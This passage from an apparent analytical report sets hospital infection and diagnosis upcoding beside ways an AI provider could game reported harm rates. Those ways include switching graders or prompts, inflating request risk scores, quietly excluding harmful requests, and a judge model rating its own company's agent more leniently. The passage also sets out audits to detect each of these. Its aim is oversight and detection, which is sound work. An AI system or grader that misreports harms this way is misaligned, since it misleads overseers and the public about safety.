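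Hospitals also have some freedom in deciding where an infection came from. *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure* (Schrank and Madaline, 2025) describes staff working backwards to rule out other sources before they attribute an infection to the central line. Several statewide studies found marked under-reporting, and most hospital epidemiologists in one survey thought that infection measures could be gamed. A proposed alternative would count every bloodstream infection found on or after a patient's fourth day in hospital, whatever its source. Staff would no longer have to judge the source, but hospitals could still lower the count by taking fewer blood samples. An AI provider could likewise report fewer harms by running its graders on less traffic.

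According to *Catheter-associated urinary tract infections (CAUTIs) and non-CAUTI hospital-onset urinary tract infections*, the changes in definition seem mainly responsible for the fall in catheter infections. They do not seem to have affected the rate of positive urine cultures, so that rate helps to show what really changed.

Rules for merging cases can raise the ratio even as they reduce the number of reported harms. For bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, CDC ignores a positive test within 14 days of an earlier one. In 2015 it started to include tests from emergency departments in that window, so more infections found on admission were counted as duplicates. CDC's model uses the number of patients who arrive infected to predict how many others will catch MRSA in hospital, so the predicted number fell by 12%. Hospitals reported 3.6% fewer infections, but their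 ratio of reported to predicted infections rose by 9.9%.

### How far the grader moves an AI harm rate

The CDC changed its definitions for every hospital at once and explained the effects, whereas a language-model provider can change its grader at any time without telling anyone. Several recent studies have graded the same outputs more than once to measure how much difference such a change could make.

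*X-AgentRed* (2026) tests AI agents that act for a user across several services. Two models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, judged whether each scenario had ended in harm. For an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the harm rate was 46.0% with Opus 5 as judge and 23.6% with GPT-5.6. It was 50.0% when a finding of harm by either judge counted, and 19.6% when both had to agree. The table lists these figures with results from Fox and colleagues and from Zhang, who reworded a grading prompt 12 times.

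| What changed | What the rate measures | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the grader's prompt (Zhang) | Harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 2.8 |
| Grading model (*X-AgentRed*) | Harmful outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.6% | 46.0% | 1.9 |
| Rule for combining two graders (*X-AgentRed*) | Harmful outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 50.0% | 2.6 |
| Standard of review (Fox and colleagues) | AI-written medical notes with an error | 28% | 97% | 3.5 |
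| Grading model, same strict instruction (Fox and colleagues) | AI-written medical notes with an error | 27.8% | 54.8% | 2.0 |
| Two kinds of error set aside (Fox and colleagues) | AI-written medical notes with an error | 24.8% | 31.3% | 1.3 |

Each of these changes is larger than the 20% gap between the provider and the reference system in the running example. The smallest, which excludes invented patient identities and dates, is well justified because the tools had no access to the patient records that would normally supply those details.

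The rates from Zhang and *X-AgentRed* come from tests designed to provoke harm, and those from Fox and colleagues concern errors in medical notes, so the factors may not carry over to a chatbot's ordinary traffic. Grading errors could matter even more in that traffic because harm is so rare. A grader that wrongly flagged 4 in every 100,000 harmless responses would add about 40 to the harm count for the provider's million requests.

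Grading two systems by the same rule does not always remove the grader's effect on the comparison. In *X-AgentRed*, two judges, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, ranked four agents in the same order of safety, and both ways of combining their verdicts gave that order too. But Opus 5 counted 2.8 times as many harmful outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.6 counted only 1.2 times as many. Opus 5 was the harsher judge of every agent except the one from its own company. Four agents are too few to establish favouritism, but the pattern is a reason not to rely on a provider's own model to judge that provider's agents.

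Rankings are least stable when systems have similar harm rates. Zhang estimated how often two models would swap ranks depending on the prompt. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had similar harm rates, swapped in 83.6% of resampled sets of requests. DeepSeek V3, which had the highest harm rate under every prompt, almost never swapped with another model.

The same numerical threshold can become stricter or more lenient when the grading model changes. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), several models scored medical answers for harm on the same scale from 0 to 1. Gemma3-27B was the strictest on all three sets of questions, and Ministral-14B was the most lenient overall. A provider that kept its threshold at 0.4 but replaced a strict grader with a lenient one would report fewer harms from the same answers.

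Graders can also misjudge the cases that still count as harm after the threshold is raised. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested three leading models on a severity scale for harm by AI agents. Each matched the reference grade more than 85% of the time, but all three gave a 4 to every case that should have received a 6, the level for harmful actions that a later step had made worse. A provider that counted only level 6 would report no harm and could still cite the graders' high agreement. The answer format can matter as much. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a children's medical system in which AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe when they had to choose between pass and fail.

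### Correcting a rubric honestly

Correcting a faulty grader is not gaming, even though it could lower a provider's harm rate considerably. The grader in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), for example, marked about 30% of plain refusals as non-refusals.

A lower count isn't necessarily more accurate, though. A physician on Fox and colleagues' team reviewed nine suspected errors that the strict AI panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine to be genuine. Zhang had no human verdicts to show which of the 12 prompts was right, and human experts may not agree either. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which three urologists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

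Even an honest review can understate harms if it rechecks only the responses that were flagged. Suppose a grader flags 240 of a provider's 1,000,000 responses as harmful, but 40 of those are harmless and it misses 40 harmful responses among the rest. Staff who recheck only the flagged responses will correctly remove the 40 false alarms and report 200 harms, although the true number is 240. To estimate the true number, they would also have to sample responses that the grader passed.

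To tell correction from gaming, a reviewer needs at least the stored responses and the original verdicts. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails against harmful requests, replaced its grader partway through, regraded every stored response without rerunning the models, and published both sets of results. The stricter grader found fewer successful attacks, but the main effect had the same direction for every pair of model and attack. Similarly, *Dropping the urine culture*, a hospital study of catheter infections, recalculated its 2014 cases under CDC's 2015 definition before comparing the years.

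The record needs each request's verdict under both the old and new rubrics, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which examined AI judges in wargame-style evaluations, a panel of judges changed 40 rulings but moved the number of passes by only 8. The record also needs both versions of the rubric, the date of the change and the reason for it, and the reference system's responses graded under the new rubric.

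Dates matter because a reason written down before anyone calculated the new harm rate cannot have been invented to justify that rate. Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend that a report on an AI judge list the criteria its designers considered and dropped. A similar list of rejected prompts would show whether a provider had tried five and kept the one that gave the lowest harm rate. If the provider regraded only its own harms, the ratio is wrong whatever the motive.

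Bastani and colleagues found that the detail of the records also mattered in hospitals. State reporting rules that required the patient's record or billing number seemed the most useful, perhaps because inspectors could then find the chart. Rules that asked only about the event had limited value, and having a state reporting system had no significant effect by itself on how hospitals reported infections. The equivalent for an AI provider would be an identifier that links each regraded harm to the original conversation.

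## Telling gaming from honest recording and real change

A provider's expected harm (E) can rise because its users send riskier requests, because it starts to record risks it used to miss (complete coding), or because it records risk that is not there (upcoding). Only upcoding is gaming, but complete coding can distort the O/E ratio just as much. Suppose the high-risk tier in the running example grows from 100,000 to 140,000 of the provider's 1,000,000 requests, and the evaluator keeps the scores at 10 and 110 per 100,000. E then rises from 200 to 240, whichever of the three caused the growth.

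| Why the high-risk tier grew | Harms per 100,000, high-risk tier | Harms per 100,000, ordinary tier | O | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it grew | 132 | 12 | 240 | 1.20 |
| Riskier cases: 40,000 high-risk requests replace ordinary ones | 132 | 12 | 288 | 1.20 |
| Complete coding: the provider finds 40,000 truly high-risk requests in the ordinary tier | 132 | 6.4 | 240 | 1.00 |
| Upcoding: the provider moves up 40,000 average ordinary requests | 98 | 12 | 240 | 1.00 |

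Complete coding lowers the ratio as much as upcoding does, even though every label is true, because the old scores count the extra risk of those 40,000 requests twice. An evaluator who remeasured the ordinary tier would cut its score to about 5 and bring E back to 200.

### Why intent does not settle the question

Health economists disagree about whether "upcoding" implies dishonesty. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, quotes a definition from the research institute RAND, under which a hospital upcodes when it records a patient as more complex than it would "if payment were unrelated to complexity". This definition includes true diagnoses that staff recorded only for the money and excludes false ones entered by mistake. The review *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior* reserves the word for deliberate coding and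 uses "DRG creep" for a broader drift that may be unplanned or reflect better documentation.

Dowd sets fraud aside and explains the rest by incentives: "Never assume malevolence when Econ 101 works just as well." His main example is Medicare Advantage, which pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member, and more for members with more recorded conditions. Many of the extra diagnoses are real but don't affect the cost of care. He cites research finding that 36.1% to 46.6% of the risk scores that came from health assessments and chart reviews were not linked to greater use of care. An AI provider could likewise raise E without false entries by adding labels that are true but do not predict harm, such as "mentions medication".

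The data also don't reveal intent. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, model an organisation that reports whatever rate of diagnoses maximises its payment minus the cost of exaggerating, where the cost depends on its reluctance to game. In their example, an insurer whose members truly have a condition 5% of the time reports 10%, and a more reluctant insurer with a true rate of 12% reports about 14%. Someone who saw only the reported rates would suspect the wrong insurer. The paper proves that any reported rate is compatible with complete honesty, because the patients may really be that ill. The data can support a ranking of organisations by what each would have recorded for the same patients. But the ranking assumes that everyone faces the same rewards and costs and that any excess over the truth is gaming, so an insurer that was merely more thorough would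 rank as keener to game.

Estimates of how much upcoding is fraud are therefore rough. Crespin and colleagues cite an estimate of about $650 million a year in Medicare's hospital programme, based on the fraud Medicare's own error checks detected. That is far below the $4.6 billion in Medicare payments that they link to unexplained growth in severity in 2019, but it leaves out any fraud the checks missed. Most research does not try to identify false records. *Methodologies to Measure Upcoding in Provider Settings* (Levin, Crespin and colleagues, 2024), the RAND review that Dowd quotes, found 39 studies that measured upcoding. Only three compared the codes with a gold standard, and the others inferred upcoding from patterns in the records.

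### Falling severity in a growing group

One such pattern appears when a group of severe cases grows and its average severity falls. In the running example, the original 100,000 high-risk requests produce 132 harms. Adding 40,000 average ordinary requests to that tier adds about 5 harms, so its rate falls from 132 to 98 per 100,000. Chance alone would produce a drop this large in fewer than one month in 100. If the provider instead moves borderline requests, with a true risk of 40 per 100,000, into the high-risk tier, that tier's rate falls to 108 and the ordinary tier's to 10.3. Both tiers then look safer although the total is still 240 harms, as happened when hospitals recoded pneumonia patients as having sepsis.

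Hospitals can check coded severity against laboratory results, which coders do not control. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* (Rhee, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) compared codes for organ failure with fixed clinical criteria in 191,695 stays with a suspected infection at two Boston hospitals from 2005 to 2013. For kidney failure, the criterion was a large rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

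| Acute kidney failure | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with the code, per 10,000 | 322 | 547 |
| Stays that met the laboratory criterion, per 10,000 | 354 | 260 |
| Share of stays meeting the criterion that had the code | 59.3% | 87.5% |
| Share of stays with the code that met the criterion | 65.2% | 41.5% |
| Average rise in creatinine among coded patients (mg/dL) | 1.99 | 1.49 |

Coding became both more complete and looser. The figures imply that coded stays meeting the criterion rose only from about 210 to 227 per 10,000, while coded stays that did not meet it rose from about 112 to 320. Some of the second increase was real, because the team deliberately chose strict criteria that excluded some patients with milder kidney injury. The effect on apparent outcomes was still large. The death rate among patients with any organ-failure code fell from 17.9% to 14.7%, but it hardly changed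 among patients with clinical signs of organ failure, from 14.1% to 13.8%.

Without laboratory data, the pattern is harder to interpret. Anthun (2021), in *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals*, studied 11 million Norwegian hospital stays from 1999 to 2012. Some diagnoses had a higher-paid "complicated" version, and the share of those stays coded as complicated rose from 27.9% to 44.0% by 2006, then levelled off. Patients with these diagnoses were 9.3 years older than other patients in 1999 but only 7.7 years older in 2012, which is consistent with hospitals upcoding healthier people. Age, readmissions and deaths still pointed towards upcoding after adjustment for other characteristics, but length of stay and other illnesses pointed the other way. The readmission and death figures cover only 2008 to 2012, when the complicated share was no longer growing, so upcoding is unlikely to explain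 them.

Severity can also fall for innocent reasons. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, quotes researchers who point out that more testing finds milder cases, so the typical diagnosed patient becomes less sick. Average severity in an AI provider's high-risk tier would fall in the same way if the provider got better at detecting risky requests, or if harmless biology questions filled the tier before school exams with no change in labelling. A safer model would also lower the harm rate in the high-risk tier, but it would normally lower the ordinary tier's rate and the total number of harms as well.

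The pattern is clearest when a provider pads its traffic. If it reports the 4,000,000 trivial automated requests from the earlier example as a separate tier, that tier will show 40 expected harms and no observed harms. The test does not detect upgraded requests that are as risky as the tier they join, so it cannot detect the double counting in the complete-coding row of the first table.

### The same case under another recorder

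If a patient gains diagnoses after moving to another hospital, the two hospitals probably record illness differently. In *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010) followed 51,914 Medicare patients who moved home between 2001 and 2003. They sorted American regions into five groups by how much hospitals and doctors spent on patients near the end of life. Among people who started in the lowest-spending group, recorded diagnoses rose by 100.8% for those who moved to a higher-spending region and by 61.7% for those who moved within the group. Each step up in spending group added 5.9% to the risk score Medicare uses for payment. The two sets of movers had similar diagnoses and scores beforehand, so differences in illness are unlikely to explain the gap. But laboratory tests and scans rose in the same way, and doctors who test more will find more real disease.

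Dragan, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices*, applied the idea to New York patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Private insurers pay hospitals more, so a hospital with many privately insured patients gains more from good coding staff and software. Patients who went from a hospital in the lowest quarter for private insurance to one in the highest gained 1.37 diagnoses, compared with patients who stayed within the lowest quarter. Those who went the other way lost 1.67. The loss is harder to explain by real changes in health, because chronic illnesses accumulate with age and rarely disappear. The differences were larger for patients with strokes and heart attacks, who have little time to choose a hospital.

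The extra diagnoses appeared on Medicaid patients' claims, for which prices are low, so staff most likely applied habits learned for private insurers to everyone. The test also cannot show which hospital was wrong. All of New York City's public hospitals were in the lowest quarter, and their operator has acknowledged under-coding in the past, but the result held when the researchers left them out.

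In *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*, Chang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 128,455 people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan in 2019. They used diagnoses from 2018 as a common baseline, because private insurers did not yet have a reason to add to them. They then compared 427 insurance contracts with others in the same area and combined the results into a national ranking. Members of the highest-ranked contracts were less likely to receive treatments that matched their recorded diagnoses, which suggests that some diagnoses were inflated or had little bearing on care. The researchers treat the ranking as a guide to whom to audit, not as proof of misreporting. It would miss inflation that every insurer practised equally.

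This test is much easier for AI, because an auditor can send identical requests to several providers' scorers instead of estimating what another provider would have recorded. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, one scorer puts 1,400 in the high-risk tier and another puts only 1,000 of those there. The 400 disputed requests would cause an average of about 0.4 harms in the reference system if they were truly high-risk and 0.04 if they were ordinary, so a single run could not show which scorer was right. The auditor would have to run each disputed request about 100 times, which would produce about 44 harms if the requests were high-risk and 4 if they were ordinary.

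Scorers may also differ for good reasons. A tutoring service for children should probably rate a sexual remark as riskier than a general chatbot would, and a scorer that normally uses a person's earlier messages may underrate a request sent without them. The comparison fails if all providers inflate their scores in the same way, or if a provider recognises the test requests and scores them more carefully than its ordinary traffic.

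### Last year's scorer on this year's traffic

Scoring new traffic with an old scorer separates changes in the requests from changes in recording. Crespin and colleagues did something similar when they used hospitals' coding habits in a base year to predict later codes. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 requests each year, and its expected harm rises from 200 to 260 from one year to the next. If last year's scorer gives 220 on this year's requests, riskier traffic accounts for 20 of the increase and the new scorer for 40. Running the reference system on the requests whose scores rose under the new scorer shows whether the increase of 40 came from complete coding or upcoding.

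A hospital cannot separate them as clearly. The American Hospital Association told Axios (*Hospital billing practices won billions in extra payments, study finds*, 2024) that simpler care had increasingly moved out of hospitals, which would leave sicker patients behind. That shift may account for some of the growth that Crespin and colleagues could not explain. If an AI provider moved its easy requests to a small model on users' phones, the remaining requests would be riskier on average, and the old scorer would show that increase.

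The old scorer, however, may give low scores to new kinds of attack or to requests that contain images, so a real increase in danger would look like inflation by the new scorer. The comparison also will not reveal whether the old scorer already exaggerated risk. Archiving scorers now would preserve a record of how providers scored traffic before a low adjusted rate brought much reward. That is close to the comparison in RAND's definition, which health economists usually have to estimate.

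### Labels that leave room for judgement

An incentive to upcode should raise diagnoses that depend on a doctor's judgement more than those that rest on clear evidence. Dragan and colleagues compared conditions that earlier research had found easy to upcode, including depression, nerve damage and complications of diabetes, with hard-to-upcode conditions such as multiple sclerosis and skull fractures. When the same Medicaid patient went to a hospital with 40% private patients instead of 10%, the chance of having at least one of the easy codes rose by 2.5 percentage points, from a base of about 59%. The chance of having one of the hard codes did not change.

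The list of hard codes also includes septicaemia (blood poisoning), although hospitals had plenty of latitude in choosing between pneumonia and sepsis. Researchers therefore have to check that supposedly clear-cut codes really are. Staff are also most likely to leave out discretionary conditions, so complete coding raises their recorded rates, as gaming does. Official guidance can have the same effect. Crespin and colleagues note that after federal agencies published instructions in 2017 on recording the type of heart failure, codes for the type became much more common.

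For AI requests, clear-cut labels might include whether the message names a controlled chemical or contains a known jailbreak. Labels such as "seems distressed" and "possible malicious intent" depend on judgement. If the judgement-based labels become more common while the clear-cut ones stay flat, the provider's scoring has probably changed more than its users have. In Zhang's experiment with grading prompts, rewording changed verdicts on copyright far more than verdicts on chemical and biological topics, so copyright may be the better place to look for such a shift.

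People may also become more distressed without naming more chemicals, for example during a recession. A provider that added a fixed amount to every score would raise E without changing the balance between the two sets of labels.

### More risk than the case mix predicts

An analyst can also predict how much illness a hospital should record and look for an excess. Mishra, Verma and colleagues (2022) did this for 182,666 pneumonia stays in 2019 in *Diagnostic Coding Intensity among a Pneumonia Inpatient Cohort*. They predicted the number of secondary diagnoses from each patient's age, sex, race, insurer, length of stay and other details, then subtracted the prediction from the actual number. They adjusted the difference for the hospital's size, ownership, region and teaching status. After these adjustments, most hospitals averaged within one diagnosis of the prediction, but a few recorded about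 five more per patient than similar hospitals did.

A large excess of diagnoses over the prediction may be honest, because patient characteristics explained only 39.2% of the variation in the number of diagnoses. The predictors can also hide upcoding. One of them was the payment group, which depends on the secondary diagnoses, so a hospital that moved patients into the highest-paid group by adding diagnoses would raise its own prediction and shrink its excess. Adjusting for region similarly removes from the excess any coding habit that a whole region shares.

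An AI version would predict risk scores from facts that the scorer does not decide, such as the product, country, language and length of the message. If the prediction is that 10% of a product's requests are high-risk and its team records 14%, someone should examine the difference, though the product may just attract users with unusual needs. Because there are few providers, an analyst might have to compare teams within one company, and would then miss a change the company made to all of them.

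### Bunching at thresholds and reporting dates

A person who adjusts scores by hand to reach the high-risk tier has no reason to raise them further than necessary, so the altered scores would tend to bunch just above the threshold. Suppose a scorer rates requests from 0 to 100, the high-risk tier starts at 50, and about 10,000 requests receive each score near that point. Raising the 40,000 requests scored 46–49 to 50–53 would empty the four scores below the threshold and double the number at the four above it. If the provider instead lowered the threshold to 46, the same 40,000 requests would enter the tier without any bunching, so checking for bunching works only if the threshold stays fixed.

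A cluster of scores at exactly 50 is weak evidence of gaming, because language models may favour round numbers and designers often put thresholds at them. If similar clusters appear at 30 and 70, where there are no thresholds, rounding is the more likely cause.

The incentive, rather than the score, can also have a cut-off. Most Americans move from private insurance to Medicare at 65, but their health doesn't change abruptly on that birthday, so a jump in recorded severity at 65 would be good evidence of upcoding. The Incidental Economist's *Upcoding Part One* describes a study of almost 50,000 surgical records that looked for such a jump among anaesthesia patients and found none, which is evidence that this incentive had little effect.

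For AI, the equivalent date is the end of a reporting period. An analyst would look at when staff created or edited each label, as well as when the request arrived. A burst of edits to old requests just before publication is harder to explain than a change in traffic, though staff may have been clearing a backlog. Recording can also vary with the time of year for reasons unrelated to deadlines. Mishra and colleagues found more excess coding in the second half of 2019 than in the first in every region, so an analyst would need several years of data before treating a year-end rise as suspicious. A provider that inflated its scores by the same small amount every week would show no change at the deadline.

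### Records that cost the recorder money

Complete coding takes effort, so hospitals may record more illness when recording becomes easier, even if the reward stays the same. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2016) used electronic medical records to separate this effect from bill inflation in Medicare stays from 2005 to 2009. In late 2007 Medicare made it harder to justify the "top code", the higher-paid version of a diagnosis. Of patients treated in 2006, 77.7% had a qualifying complication under the old criteria and 40.3% under the new ones.

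Before the change, hospitals used the top code more when it paid more, which fits bill inflation, but they stopped doing so afterwards. Hospitals that already had electronic records then increased their use of top codes by 2.0 percentage points relative to hospitals without them. The increase came entirely from medical patients, for whom use rose by 2.67 points. Use fell by 1.87 points for surgical patients, and surgeons use the electronic systems less.

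This pattern alone could mean that software makes inflation easier, since it prompts doctors for diagnoses that raise payments. But from late 2008 Medicare also penalised hospitals for certain preventable complications, and the hospitals with electronic records reported more of them. They left fewer present-on-admission flags inconclusive, although clear flags lost them money in the short run. A hospital that only wanted more revenue would have reported fewer complications. The economists concluded that after 2007 the cost of documentation mattered more than bill inflation. They note that hospitals had a longer-term reason to report accurately, because Medicare's audits could find unreported complications.

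A similar test applies to an AI provider that adopts a better labelling model. If the provider applies the model evenly, it should find risks in requests and harms in responses that it used to miss, so both E and O should rise. If E rises by 20% and O stays the same, the provider may have used the better model only on requests, where finding more risk improves its rate. The difference could also be innocent, because Hu and colleagues found that graders are not equally good at detecting risk in prompts and in responses. A provider could also pass the test by finding a few more minor harms while greatly inflating its risk scores.

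### Forty requests in a million

These tests mostly examine recorded risk, so they are poor at detecting a provider that excludes harms. Removing 40 harmful requests hardly changes E or the number of requests. No tier grows, scores don't bunch, last year's scorer gives almost the same total as this year's, and identical requests receive identical scores from every provider.

Excluding 40 requests that led to harm lowers the number of harms from 240 to 200. If 22 of those requests come from the high-risk tier and 18 from the ordinary tier, the rates fall to 110 and 10 per 100,000, the same rates a system would produce if it had truly become a sixth safer. Reclassifying those 40 harms as too mild to count would also produce these rates, and all 40 requests would still be in the log with their original risk scores.

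Hospital researchers have sometimes found useful comparison groups, such as the hospitals exempt from readmission penalties in Ibrahim's study or the states with strict reporting rules in Bastani and colleagues' study. Language-model providers do not yet fall into such groups, so an investigator would have to find the 40 requests and read them.

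## Audits that re-score requests and outcomes

In a re-scoring audit, someone other than the provider scores a sample of its requests and outcomes again. Tests on totals can suggest that a provider has relabelled traffic, but an audit checks the labels directly and can find a few dozen missing harms that barely change the totals. Audits are slow or expensive because people have to read conversations or pay to run them again, so the auditor needs to know how many to sample and from where.

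### Re-scoring the high-risk tier

Suppose the provider in the running example has moved 40,000 ordinary requests into its high-risk tier. The tier now holds 140,000 requests, which raises expected harm (E) from 200 to 240 and lowers the O/E ratio from 1.2 to 1.0.

The auditor starts from the full log, including any requests the provider excluded, and draws a separate random sample from each tier. A random sample of 100 requests from all the provider's traffic would include only about 14 high-risk ones, of which 4 would be wrongly labelled, while a sample of 100 from the high-risk tier would include about 29 wrong labels.

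The auditor then removes the provider's scores and labels and mixes the two tiers' requests, so reviewers cannot tell what the provider decided. People tend to defer to an answer they have already seen. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Reviewers apply the written definition of "high-risk" to each request without seeing the response.

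Reviewers' mistakes will cause some of their disagreements with the provider. If reviewers mislabel 10% of requests of either kind, they will dispute about 10 of every 100 labels in an honest tier and about 33 of every 100 in this one. The auditor can measure the reviewers' mistake rate with a slower second review of some requests and correct for it: (33 − 10) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) gives about 29 wrong labels per 100.

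If 29% of the tier is scored too high, about 40,600 requests each carry 0.001 too much expected harm. Correcting them all lowers E by about 41, to 199, and returns the ratio to 1.2. Correcting only the 29 requests that the reviewers found would lower E by 0.029 and leave the ratio at 1.0, so the auditor has to extrapolate from the sample to the whole tier.

The table shows how precise the corrected ratio would be if the reviewers made no mistakes.

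| High-risk requests re-scored | Wrong labels expected | Corrected O/E (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 1.09 to 1.34 |
| 100 | 29 | 1.13 to 1.28 |
| 200 | 57 | 1.15 to 1.26 |
| 400 | 114 | 1.16 to 1.24 |

Re-scoring even 35 requests is enough to reject the reported ratio of 1.0. But these ranges cover only the audit's sampling error. In another month the same system might cause 210 harms or 270. That variation alone gives the ratio a range of about 1.05 to 1.35, which re-scoring more requests does not narrow.

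The auditor should also sample the ordinary tier, because an audit of the high-risk tier alone can only lower E. If 1% of the 860,000 ordinary requests are really high-risk, reclassifying them would add about 9 expected harms to E. A sample of 1,000 ordinary requests would include about 10 of them, enough to estimate the missing expected harms to within about 5.

Where the written definition of "high-risk" is vague, the auditor can run the reference system on the tier's requests instead of asking for opinions, but this needs a much larger sample than reading the requests does. In a random sample of 10,000 requests from the tier, the labels would predict 11 harms and the reference system would cause about 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

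### Harms too rare to find at random

Suppose the provider has left its risk scores alone but excluded 40 requests that ended in harm. A 1% random sample of all traffic, or 10,000 requests, has only a 33% chance of including at least one of the 40 (1 − 0.99^40). The auditor would need to sample about 72,000 requests for a 95% chance, and still could not tell from finding one or two how many had been excluded.

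The auditor should therefore read every excluded request whose response the provider's grader marked as harmful, 40 in this case. The provider gains nothing by excluding 1,000 harmless requests as cover, since the auditor can skip those. If the provider excluded requests before grading them, the auditor has to grade all the exclusions first. A provider could also delete requests from the log, which the auditor could detect only by comparing the log with another record, such as serial numbers or billing data.

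Reclassified harms need the same treatment. The auditor judges every response that any version of the grader has flagged (240 in the running example) under one rubric.

Harms that the provider's grader never flagged are much harder to find. If reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged responses and find no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would leave as many as 1,000 harms among the million. To rule out more than 40, they would have to read about 75,000 responses and find nothing. High agreement with the provider isn't reassuring either, because a grader that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.976% of the provider's responses. Abou Mrad and colleagues illustrate this with two invented sets of 100 medical notes. An AI judge agrees with clinicians on 90 notes in each set, but it catches 90% of the unsafe notes in the set where they are common and none in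 the set that has only five.

An auditor can read fewer responses by first running a second grader, built by someone else and set to flag anything doubtful, over all the unflagged responses. If it flags 2,000, including all 40 harms that the first grader missed, a random 500 of the 2,000 would contain about 10 harms, which gives an estimate of 40 with a range of roughly 19 to 61. Reading all 2,000 would find all 40. Harms that both graders missed would still go uncounted, so the auditor also needs the random sample of unflagged responses, at least to estimate how many there could be.

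### How Medicare audits recorded diagnoses

The United States already audits recorded risk in this way in Medicare Advantage, whose private insurers earn more for members with more recorded illness. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets the payments by adding up factors for a member's age, sex and illnesses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the audits. In 2023 an 80-year-old man living at home would have scored 0.556 for age and sex, 0.105 for diabetes without complications and 0.421 for rheumatoid arthritis, and his insurer would have received 108.2% of the base payment. Falsely reporting the diabetes would have added 10.5% of the base payment. CMS estimates that it pays insurers more than $10 billion a year for diagnoses that medical records do not support, about 7% of all its payments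 to them.

CMS's *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) describes the current audits. CMS generates a random seed, sorts the eligible members by an identifier and uses statistical software to draw 35, 50, 100 or 200 of them, depending on the number eligible in the contract. For each audited condition, the insurer must send a signed record of a face-to-face visit in the right year that supports the diagnosis. CMS also gives the insurer a list of all the eligible members. With the seed, an insurer could use that list to repeat the draw and confirm that nobody had picked the members by hand.

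CMS uses its own models to predict how far each member's risk score would fall under audit, and it samples only from the top quarter. In *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that audits for 2018 and 2019 drew from the top tenth. Targeting finds more errors for each record read, but the resulting error rate applies only to the group that CMS sampled from, and CMS extrapolates only to that group. An auditor of an AI provider would have to limit its estimates in the same way. Suppose reviewers sampled from the 35,000 most suspicious requests in the provider's high-risk tier and found that 80% had wrong labels. That would imply 28,000 errors among those requests. Applying 80% to the whole tier of 140,000 would give 112,000 errors, when the true number is 40,000.

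The audits test whether a record supports the diagnosis, not whether the illness raised the cost of care. The Justice Department cites the health department's inspector general, who found that in 2017 insurers received $2.7 billion for diagnoses that came only from reviews of old charts and were not linked to any treatment. Such a diagnosis could pass an audit if a doctor had documented it at a visit. An audit of AI risk labels would likewise pass true labels that do not predict harm, unless the auditor also ran the reference system.

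For many years CMS recovered money only for the members it had sampled, so the sums were small. In 2010 it proposed to extrapolate from the sample to members it had not audited. Insurers replied that this would leave them underpaid, because CMS sets the price of each illness from traditional Medicare's records, which nobody audits in the same way. If those records contain many false diagnoses, the average cost of treating a "diabetic" in them is too low, and an insurer that receives that price only for real diabetics will lose money.

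The same argument also applies to AI. Suppose the reference data were labelled as loosely as the provider's, so that the reference high-risk tier also contained 40,000 ordinary requests for every 100,000 truly high-risk ones. The tier's score would be about 81 per 100,000 instead of 110. An auditor who strictly removed the provider's 40,000 wrong labels but kept the score of 81 would calculate an E of 171 and a ratio of 1.4, although the true ratio is 1.2.

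CMS at first planned an allowance that would let insurers keep part of the money. It dropped the idea after its own study concluded that errors in traditional Medicare's data had no systematic effect on payments, a finding that some insurers disputed with their own studies. Its 2023 rule adopted extrapolation without the allowance, relying mainly on two other arguments: insurers are not entitled to payment for unsupported diagnoses, and an allowance would correct prices only for the plans CMS happened to audit. Those arguments are reasonable when the aim is to recover money, but a harm-rate audit aims for an accurate ratio, so the auditor has to relabel the reference data to the same standard first.

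The insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. The judge found that CMS had changed its justification between the proposed rule and the final one, but did not decide whether extrapolation was fair. The government has appealed.

CMS has kept auditing in the meantime. On March 20, 2026, it notified insurers of audits for payment year 2020, and on May 29 it notified them of audits for 2021. Insurers in the 2024 round have until February 5, 2027 to submit records. CMS designed that round to calculate extrapolated sums but has not decided whether to collect them. On November 16 it proposed further changes to the audits, which it estimates could bring in about $9 billion per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment on the proposal until January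 19, 2027.

The inspector general, which runs separate audits, reported in September that a Humana plan and a UnitedHealthcare plan had often exaggerated their members' health needs, which brought in almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

### The same cut for everyone

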